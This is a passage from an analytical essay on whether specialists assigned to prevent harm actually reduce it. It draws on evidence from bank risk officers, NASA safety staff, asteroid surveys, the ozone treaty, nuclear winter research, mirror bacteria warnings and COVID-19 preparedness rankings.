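A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk manager and avoid mortgage securities, in which case the board's caution would explain the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent caution. They also used a method that allows a bank's risk to influence its controls as well as the reverse. But a board that became more cautious could still have both strengthened its risk department and sold its riskiest assets.

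The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. These banks' holdings of new, untested derivatives then rose sharply. According to a summary by the software vendor Ncontracts, *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the study covered the 157 largest American banks and found that those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

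The sociologists think the risk officers' goals are part of the explanation. The officers had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, which means profit relative to the risk taken, and someone with that aim may see an unused margin of safety as waste. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers reduced these margins and used derivatives to bring risk up to the edge of what the rules allowed. This is unusual for people hired to satisfy a regulator. Compliance staff more often exaggerate the threat of government penalties to expand their own role, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), the abstract of a talk by Dobbin. People worry that risk specialists will exaggerate in the same way. The bank study suggests that they can also end up serving the activity they were hired to restrain.

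The sociologists' other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel free to be less careful after doing something responsible. Pernell suggested to the University of Toronto that creating a senior risk post led the other managers to think somebody else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Warren Buffett seems to have had a similar worry. Governance Intelligence quotes him as saying that a chief executive "must not delegate risk control".

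Licensing could outweigh a risk officer's work. In an invented example, a bank's traders think of 100 dangerous deals a year and drop 50 out of caution, so 50 go ahead. The bank then appoints a risk officer, and the traders relax and drop only 10. The officer stops 40% of the remaining 90, so 54 go ahead, four more than before. If the traders relaxed just as much but the officer had enough power to stop 80% of the 90, only 18 would go ahead.

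In the study by Pernell and colleagues, cause and effect may be reversed, because a bank that planned to buy more derivatives had good reason to hire someone who understood them. The study's outcome, derivatives holdings, is also a less direct measure of danger than losses, because derivatives can reduce a bank's risk as well as add to it.

The two papers would be compatible if a risk manager's effect depends on their authority and independence. Ellul and Yerramilli scored those qualities, whereas Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had appointed a chief risk officer. A bank that gave someone the title but no power would license risk-taking without restraining it. Chief risk officers did hold very different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted influence over important decisions and others that wanted formal control, by building risk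 into the bank's performance measures.

I find this only partly convincing, because it leaves out what the risk officers wanted.

If risk managers favoured derivatives, as Pernell and colleagues argue, giving them more power would have led their banks to hold more. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that powerful risk managers mostly used their power to hold risk down, or that boards gave power mainly to people who would. To tell which is true, researchers would need to study banks whose risk managers were strong or weak for reasons unrelated to the banks' own plans.

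### Safety staff at NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA employed people whose main job was safety. But the shuttle programme bought their services from NASA's regional centres, so they depended for their living on the programme they were overseeing. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. The official who advised the programme on safety also ran headquarters' review of its safety, so he was assessing his own work.

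Safety staff were present in the groups that dealt with the foam strike, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent". Engineers who were analysing the damage, and who did not have safety jobs, raised the alarm. They asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it.

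The independence of NASA's safety staff had been an issue for 17 years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes continued to fund the safety staff at the centres. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a NASA-appointed team did so again in 1999.

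The Board proposed a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

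The Board supported its case for independence with examples of organisations that had it. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Aerospace Corporation checks Air Force rockets before launch, free of cost and schedule pressure. Its involvement was associated with a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Board picked organisations it already regarded as successful, and military and commercial launches differ in many other ways. The Navy's record makes an accident rate above about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year unlikely, but it can't rule out a lower one.

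The Board also studied only one accident, and it already knew the outcome. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and safety staff with their own budget might have dismissed it too. Independent staff would at least have needed the means to investigate. The Board observed that safety staff who objected in a meeting usually faced people with more information and more ability to analyse it. The Aerospace Corporation, by contrast, had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories.

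The Navy's arrangement may also have limited the kind of licensing that Pernell and colleagues describe. Its reactor programme gave responsibility for safety to the engineers who set the technical requirements, not to a separate office. Other engineers therefore had less reason to assume that someone else was taking care of safety.

### Would the same work for rare catastrophes?

If work on catastrophic risk achieved even the smallest benefit found in these studies, a 3% reduction, it would be very cost-effective. In the earlier comparison, a hundred specialists facing an annual risk of 0.1% had to reduce that risk by one part in two thousand to match the health programme, and a 3% reduction is sixty times as large. But the nurses and inspectors had advantages that many risk researchers lack.

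Hospital staff assigned to prevent infections could find out whether they were succeeding. The CDC later ran a national system for monitoring hospital infections, and *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections* (Gaynes, Richards and colleagues, 2001) lists what made it work: rates that hospitals could compare with each other's, enough trained staff, and a way of getting the results to the people treating patients. A nurse whose new procedure failed could see infections continue and try something else, but someone trying to prevent extinction may never get comparable feedback.

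Bank risk managers were in between. They learned every quarter whether the bank was making money, but learned what would happen in a severe crisis perhaps once in a career. This may help explain why the evidence on banks is the most divided. People who get frequent feedback on profit and rarely get any on disaster can easily come to prioritise profit.

The nurses and inspectors also mostly knew what to do, and the problem was getting people to do it. Some specialists in rare catastrophes are in a similar position, such as those who try to get laboratories to follow existing safety rules. Others are still looking for a remedy, and inspectors help little when nobody knows what they should require. The hospital and workplace studies are therefore much better evidence for enforcing known precautions than for researching dangers nobody yet knows how to prevent.

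The power of people assigned to prevent harm varies just as much. A government inspector can penalise an employer, but a university researcher who thinks an experiment is too dangerous can usually only publish an article saying so. Safety teams at AI companies are closer to the decisions, but the companies they check pay their salaries, just as the shuttle programme paid its safety staff.

Licensing would be harder to notice when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If doctors washed their hands less because the hospital had hired an infection-control nurse, infections would rise and somebody would probably ask why. If a government funded a small research institute and then stopped worrying about pandemics, it might see nothing wrong for decades.

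Licensing should matter least for the most neglected dangers, because people are taking few precautions that they could relax. It is a more serious concern in fields such as biology, where many scientists already think about the safety of their own experiments and might do so less if they believed a specialist was doing it for them.

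## Historical cases: asteroids, ozone, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria

The harms that researchers have counted in hospitals, workplaces and banks could not end a civilisation. For dangers of that size there are only single cases, so researchers need process tracing, which follows events from the first warning to the decision it supposedly caused. A defender of risk research might cite asteroids, the ozone layer, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria. The record usually shows who first saw the danger and whether looking for it was their job, but working out what would have happened without them takes more guesswork.

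### How the asteroid search began

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, in Italy, had taken to form. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but falls steadily in dust from space. The clay contained far more iridium than this dust could explain. In 1980 the two men and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, none of whom had been looking for threats to humanity, proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and killed off the dinosaurs.

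Astronomers who already studied asteroids and comets turned the idea into a programme. A working group that NASA sponsored in 1991 designed the Spaceguard Survey, a plan to find most near-Earth objects wider than 1 km within a decade. An impact by one of these could disrupt the climate and kill billions of people. The astronomer Alan Harris recalled in a 2008 commentary for *Nature*, reprinted in Morrison's *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (2008), that the idea was slow to catch on within NASA. A NASA official did not tell Congress until May 1998 that the agency was committed to finding 90% of these objects within ten years.

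The working group's report alone probably did not persuade the government, or the commitment would have come in 1992 or 1993. Two events came between the report and the commitment. In July 1994, pieces of a broken comet hit Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth. Astronomy (2025) describes this as the wake-up call for Congress and NASA. In March 1998, astronomers announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might come dangerously close in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. Most likely, the Jupiter impacts created the political will, and the astronomers had a plan ready. The shock was itself partly a result of searching, since Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy were hunting for comets and asteroids when they discovered the comet.

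The search went well once it was funded. In 1998, astronomers knew of about 200 kilometre-size asteroids, roughly 20% of the total. By June 2008 they had found 742, which Harris estimated was 79%. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, or about 95%, with an estimated 50 still to find.

Nobody knows the exact total, because telescopes measure brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, used infrared observations to correct for this and estimated a total of 830, give or take 60. That is fewer than NASA says it has already found, but on either count few can be left to find.

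Before the survey, the estimated chance that an object between 1 and 10 km wide would hit the Earth in the next century was about 1 in 5,000, according to *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021). The survey's results lowered that estimate to about 1 in 120,000. For objects of 10 km or more, the estimate fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

### When knowing becomes safety

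The surveys showed that the risk from asteroids was low, but they did not lower it, because they did not change any asteroid's course. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares the surveys to looking both ways before crossing the street, which has no effect on the cars. An asteroid's course is very nearly fixed, so it either will hit the Earth in the next century or it won't, and the astronomers were finding out which.

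Some of the fall in the estimates came from recalculating how many asteroids exist. Harris calculated that middle-sized ones, roughly 50 to 500 metres wide, are scarcer than a 2003 NASA report had assumed. This removed about two-thirds of the risk in that report, as he put it, "without even looking at the sky".

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) treats research like this as a purchase of information and uses near-Earth objects as its example. On that approach, the survey was worth paying for because it might have found an asteroid heading for Earth, provided someone could then act on the discovery. Early warning makes an asteroid much easier to deflect. A push that changes its speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 300 km off course in a year and over 3,000 km in ten years, and orbital effects usually increase the shift further.

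For decades governments paid much less attention to deflecting asteroids than to finding them. Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015), in *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, report that only about 3% of NASA's 2013 funding for near-Earth objects went to ways of averting an impact. (The lead author is a second asteroid scientist called Alan W. Harris.) The first real test of deflection came in September 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The crash shortened the moonlet's orbital period by about half an hour, far more than the mission needed to succeed.

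A 10 km asteroid has about 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. According to SpaceNews, the National Research Council thought that the available methods would be adequate against all but the most energetic objects, given enough warning. Knowledge is therefore more complete for the asteroids that would be hardest to deflect than for those people have some hope of deflecting.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. SpaceRef's *NAS* reports that the goal was impossible because Congress had provided no new money and the administration hadn't asked for any. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located about 40% of an estimated 25,000. It adds that humanity currently has no way to deflect them. The DART mission showed that deflection can work, but no spacecraft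 is ready to repeat it.

One of these objects could destroy a city but wouldn't end civilisation. How often they hit is uncertain. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) puts it at about once every 11,000 years, while the National Research Council's figure was once every 30,000 years. The 2025 estimate is based on a simulation in which three of five million asteroids struck the Earth, so one more or one fewer hit would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

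Smaller asteroids still arrive without warning. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. According to Harris and colleagues, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first heard about it from Twitter.

The warning system did better with 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile, part of an impact-warning network, discovered it in December 2024. By 18 February 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had risen to 3.1%. Within about a week, further observations had practically ruled out an impact on that date.

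A rise and sudden fall like this is normal. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a very long strip of space on the day of the possible impact. Each new observation shortens the strip. While the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share, so the probability of an impact rises. Usually the strip eventually becomes too short to include the Earth, and the probability drops sharply. The astronomers had made no mistake, but it probably looked like a false alarm to newspaper readers.

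### What the survey cost per life

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use Spaceguard to argue that people can do a great deal of good for the far future at a reasonable price. They put Spaceguard's cost by 2012 at $71 million. The chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid in the next century was 1 in 1.5 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction and that early detection would reduce this risk by 5%. On these figures, Spaceguard lowered the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion.

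The number of lives this saves depends almost entirely on how many people would otherwise live in the future. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future people, every $100 saved 500 million lives. On their most restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, which assumes humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, $100 saved 0.05 lives. That is only twice the 0.025 lives they estimate $100 of malaria nets would save.

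The restricted estimate is more interesting to test because it doesn't rely on people settling the galaxy, but it is sensitive to the assumed cost. Newberry, whose assumptions Greaves and MacAskill follow, put the total cost by 2019 at about $600 million. Some of the later money went on looking for smaller asteroids, so the fair figure for the large ones is probably between the two. At $600 million, the cost per life saved is $18,000, and malaria nets, at about $4,000, are the better buy.

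Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raises a more basic objection to such calculations: later dangers shorten the future humanity can expect if it survives this one. The same point follows from the simple model in *High risk, low reward*. If humanity faces a constant 1% risk of extinction from all causes each century, and 10 billion people live in each century, surviving the present century secures about a trillion lives, so 10<sup>14</sup> is a hundred times too many. If the risk is 20% a century, survival secures only 50 billion. The table applies these corrections and adds a row for people alive at the time of a smaller impact, using NASA's 1992 estimate that an object of 1 to 10 km would kill a quarter of humanity.

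| Lives counted | Cost per life if the survey cost $71 million | Cost per life if it cost $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| People whom a 1–10 km impact would kill | $3,700 | $31,600 |
| Future people, if 10<sup>14</sup> would otherwise live | $2,100 | $18,000 |
| Future people, at a 1% extinction risk per century | $213,000 | $1.8 million |
| Future people, at a 20% extinction risk per century | $4.3 million | $36 million |

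The first row is the most solid because it doesn't depend on any view about the distant future. If we use the lower cost figure, Spaceguard did about as well as malaria nets just by protecting people against an ordinary catastrophe.

Every figure in the table still depends on the 5% reduction, which Newberry calls a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. With decades of warning, the chance of deflecting a 1 km object might be much higher. If it were 50%, the costs in the first row would fall by 90%.

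The table may also overstate how much the survey achieved. Harris wrote in 2008 that the three known asteroids of about 10 km were almost certainly the only ones. Astronomers discovered Eros, the second largest near-Earth asteroid, at the Berlin Observatory in 1898 (ESA, 2026) and Ganymed, the largest, in 1924. Ordinary astronomers had therefore dealt with much of the extinction risk long before anyone thought of Spaceguard. The survey's contribution was to show that there were hardly any other asteroids that large.

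Ordinary astronomy would eventually have found most of the kilometre-size asteroids without Spaceguard. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, will discover huge numbers of asteroids, though finding them is only one of its purposes. If Rubin would have done the same job 25 years later, Spaceguard made a difference mainly to the risk of impacts in those 25 years. That assumption multiplies the costs in the first row by about four, to $15,000 and $126,000 per life.

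American agencies commonly spend up to about $10 million to prevent a death, so Spaceguard was still an excellent use of public money. But it isn't good evidence that work on existential risk beats the best charities by a factor of thousands.

### Ozone: ordinary chemists and a lawsuit

By the early 1970s, manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for forty years, first as refrigerator coolants and later as spray-can propellants. The British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of them in the air over the Atlantic. He reported in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard.

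Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these measurements and wondered where the gases ended up. He and a new colleague, Mario Molina, published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes free again after destroying each one. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

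Neither man's job was to look for catastrophes, so the discovery counts in favour of general science. Someone else would probably have made it soon by combining two existing results. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, while considering exhaust from the planned space shuttle, and Lovelock had published his measurements.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, was less reassured. He pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to build its products around bromine compounds, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause. General science identified the problem in time partly because chlorine destroys ozone relatively slowly.

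Turning the discovery into a treaty took thirteen years, and people who focused on the danger made a difference during that time. Rowland and Molina publicly called for an end to CFC emissions in 1974, which many of their colleagues thought improper for scientists. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the government to ban CFCs in spray cans. A ban on most such uses took effect in 1978. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pumps.

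Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder, and progress stopped. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the Environmental Protection Agency for not following through on its earlier plans, and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate. American producers now faced possible national rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors, which gave them a reason to prefer a treaty. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

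In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third. They knew this because the station had taken the same measurement every year since the 1950s, before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. The aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing. The protocol is therefore a good example of anticipation, because the negotiators committed themselves before the strongest proof came in.

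This treaty probably prevented less damage than unlimited CFCs would have done. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. But people would surely have noticed and acted long before then. Those aircraft measurements would have happened without a treaty, and in March 1988, days after an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

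A more realistic guess is that a treaty would have come several years later without the advocates. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, even a few years' delay would have caused extra cancers long afterwards. The development of substitutes doesn't explain the treaty, because they cost more than CFCs and DuPont resumed work on them only when it expected regulation to create a market.

### Nuclear winter: did anyone in power change course?

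For nearly forty years after Hiroshima, the people whose job was to understand nuclear explosions studied blast, heat and fallout, and paid almost no attention to smoke. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published a long study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war that covered dust and ozone but left out the soot from burning cities. Crutzen and the chemist John Birks noticed the omission in 1982, while writing an article for an environmental journal.

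Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS) published a follow-up in *Science* in December 1983. Most were atmospheric or planetary scientists. They had worked on Martian dust storms and volcanic eruptions, and some had modelled the dust from the Alvarez asteroid. They calculated that soot from a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to push temperatures far inland well below freezing, even in summer. In one of their scenarios, bombing cities with only 100 megatons, a small fraction of the arsenals, produced a severe effect.

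Their one-dimensional model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or oceans to supply heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn, although they still expected terrible damage to farming.

Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Since 2007 Toon, Alan Robock and others have used modern climate models to argue that soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years, and that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause famine elsewhere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found much less cooling, mainly because its simulated fires sent less soot that high.

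Before the dispute was settled, Sagan argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger nuclear winter, a threshold he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He had announced the results in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, two months before the paper appeared.

The best evidence that leaders listened comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The research could have reached him through the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who publicised the Soviet studies and also advised Gorbachev. Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview with *The New York Times* in February 1985, and compared it with the summer snow that had followed a great volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century.

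The dates fit less well. Reagan had said in April 1982, twenty months before the *Science* paper, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that this supported the administration's existing policies, including missile defence. The American stockpile had been shrinking, on and off, since its peak in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, but Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to reduce it, and the Chernobyl accident that April had reminded him of the effects of radiation.

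If nuclear winter had driven the negotiations, the limits would probably have reflected Sagan's threshold. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads, at least three times his upper figure. Gorbachev was also speaking more than a decade later, to a sympathetic interviewer, about a decision that reflected well on him. Minutes or memos from 1985 and 1986 in which Soviet leaders used the climate studies to argue for particular cuts would be much stronger evidence. On current evidence, nuclear winter seems to have given both leaders another argument for cuts they already wanted.

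The case doesn't fully support either side of the debate. Independent scientists noticed a possible catastrophe that official experts had missed for decades, which suggests that someone should be looking for such risks. But these scientists weren't specialists in catastrophe either, and the most famous of them campaigned on results from a model that his colleagues soon found too simple.

### Mirror bacteria: a danger that doesn't exist yet

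Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and nobody is likely to for at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could do irreversible global harm, and recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article.

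Most of the 38 were ordinary biologists, with expertise in subjects such as immunity, ecology and plant disease, and two had won Nobel Prizes. The people who brought them together came largely from the field of catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on existential risk, supported the project. A related charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has organised much of the discussion since.

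The clearest evidence of an effect comes from Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. She had been working towards a mirror cell with public money, and changed direction after studying the risks in detail with the group. Some of her co-authors had also seen a mirror cell as a long-term goal. Few other scientists are known to have given up a line of research because of a risk assessment and to have said so themselves.

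Biologists would probably have raised the alarm at some point anyway as the technology came closer, but by then more careers and companies might have depended on continuing. In 2010 the magazine *Wired* ran an article on mirror cells that included a very similar warning. It had no visible effect, and nine years later the US National Science Foundation was funding Adamala and her colleagues. Nobody in the field took up the idea for fourteen years. The difference seems to be that somebody then paid for a serious investigation and recruited the right experts, including the people who wanted to build mirror cells.

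Institutions have responded quickly compared with the other three cases. Scientists, ethicists and policy people met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding, however, and so far following it has only meant giving up something nobody could yet do.

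Some researchers also worry that the alarm will spread to work on mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines. The 38 scientists exempted most of that work, but funders and regulators may not make the same distinction.

The steps from assessment to changed behaviour are easier to trace here than in any of the other cases. It is much harder to tell whether the change made anyone safer, because the danger is theoretical and will remain so if everyone follows the advice.

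### Remembered warnings are not a sample

Four well-known cases can't show how often warnings work. People remember Molina and Rowland because they were right and governments acted. Nobody keeps a list of the chemists who spent the 1970s worrying about substances that turned out to be harmless, or of the dangers that a specialist described correctly when no one listened. A sceptic can answer an advocate's example of ozone with Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

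Successful prevention makes it harder to judge whether a warning was right. Suppose specialists warn of a hundred dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, and governments respond to every warning with remedies that work. No disasters follow. On average, five of the warnings prevented a catastrophe and 95 were false alarms, but outsiders can't tell which were which. If governments had ignored all hundred, there would have been about five disasters, and people would eventually have credited the specialists who predicted them and wished they had listened. A society that acts on its specialists' warnings will therefore tend to remember them as alarmists.

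This difficulty is less of a problem for ozone, because chemists could keep measuring. Chlorine in the stratosphere rose, levelled off after the treaty and began to fall, and the Antarctic hole has slowly started to heal. It is also less of a problem for asteroids, since anyone can check an orbit. No comparable measurement exists for mirror bacteria, or for nuclear winter short of a nuclear war.

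People also remember reassurances selectively. The blog post *Don't Worry* revives a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear nuclear chain reactions. The article relied on a French experiment in which the reaction had died out. The experimenters cautioned that this might hold only for their set-up, but the article added that most scientists thought it was probably true in general. Within a few years, engineers had changed the conditions and built both reactors and bombs. People still share the story because the reassurance was wrong, whereas the thousands of sound reassurances from the same period are much duller to read.

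A fairer test would take a list of risks written before the outcomes were known and follow every item on it. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks contains such a list, with about twenty entries, from asteroids to badly programmed superintelligence. After 24 years, almost none of them has been settled either way.

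## COVID-19 as a test of pandemic preparedness

Pandemic specialists had warned for years of a pandemic like COVID-19. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise in which an imaginary new coronavirus killed 65 million people. Six days later, the center helped publish a ranking of how well 195 countries had prepared for an outbreak. COVID-19 then reached nearly all of them, so researchers could check whether the countries that had done more of what specialists recommended had fewer deaths.

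### The index and its two best pupils

The ranking was the Global Health Security Index. Johns Hopkins produced it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research, according to GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). Open Philanthropy, which later supported the work on mirror bacteria, helped fund the index.

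CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* describes how researchers scored countries for the index. They answered 140 questions about each country, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating patients and keeping to international agreements. The sixth, risk environment, covers broader conditions such as inequality and how well the government works. The researchers used only public information, so they could give a country points for its laws and written plans but could not tell whether its leaders would follow them.

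The average score was just over 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and led four of the six categories, but ranked 19th for risk environment. The United Kingdom came second.

Two years later the United States had recorded more than 700,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country. Patel and Sridhar (2021) point out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that the United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths its chief scientific adviser had called a good outcome. Large countries tend to have higher death totals because they have more people. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* compares excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, and finds that Russia, Mexico and several other countries lost more people per head than the United States. Still, the results of the two top-ranked countries did not reflect their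 rankings.

The index's makers replied in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that their main finding had been that no country was fully prepared, including the one ranked first. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

### Trust predicted infections and preparedness scores did not

The most thorough early comparison, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*), covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021, using estimates corrected for unreported deaths. It separated how many people caught the virus from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. Taiwan and Vietnam, for example, prevented most infections but had high fatality ratios.

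They then estimated what each country's figures would have been under average conditions. They adjusted the infection figures for season, altitude, population density, income and likely past exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution, income and several other factors. Age alone accounted for 47% of the differences in fatality between countries.

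Finally, they compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the World Health Organization's preparedness reviews had a meaningful association with infections or fatality. Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, told Devex that they had "tortured the data looking for a relationship" (*how did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*). Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did well.

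Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries with more trust in government. If these links are causal, bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Trust had no clear link with the fatality ratio, which is a little odd because the more trusting countries also vaccinated more people.

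This is good evidence for the critics. Pandemic specialists did not create Danish trust, which probably owes much more to honest officials and a long record of effective government. Bollyky and colleagues found that people trust each other less where corruption and inequality are high.

But measures of two other general mechanisms, health-care capacity and government effectiveness, predicted no better than the preparedness scores. The researchers had also adjusted for income before making these comparisons, so they could not show whether economic growth had protected anyone. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Specialists may also be able to build some trust. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained pastors, imams and young community leaders to visit households every day and find people who were ill.

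### How a well-prepared country can look worse

In the earliest studies, countries with higher preparedness scores surprisingly seemed to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which used deaths reported by July 2020, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31.

Well-prepared countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have more old people and count their deaths more carefully. A hypothetical example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people. In the well-prepared country, 20% of people are over 65, and the virus kills 1% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. In the badly prepared country, only 4% are over 65, but the virus is twice as deadly at every age and officials record a quarter of the deaths. The well-prepared country has 24,000 deaths, while the badly prepared one has 17,600 and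 records only 4,400.

| Measure | Well prepared, older population | Badly prepared, younger population |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 240 | 44 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 people | 240 | 176 |
| Actual deaths, divided by the number expected at the first country's death rates | 1 | 2 |

The badly prepared country appears to have done five times better, even though a person of any given age was twice as likely to die there. Correcting the death count removes most of this apparent advantage, and adjusting for age then reverses the ranking.

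In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) compared 183 countries' scores on the index with their excess deaths, adjusted for age. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Higher scores were correlated with slightly more deaths before the age adjustment (0.11) but with fewer deaths after it (−0.39). With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths, which averaged 1.79 worldwide.

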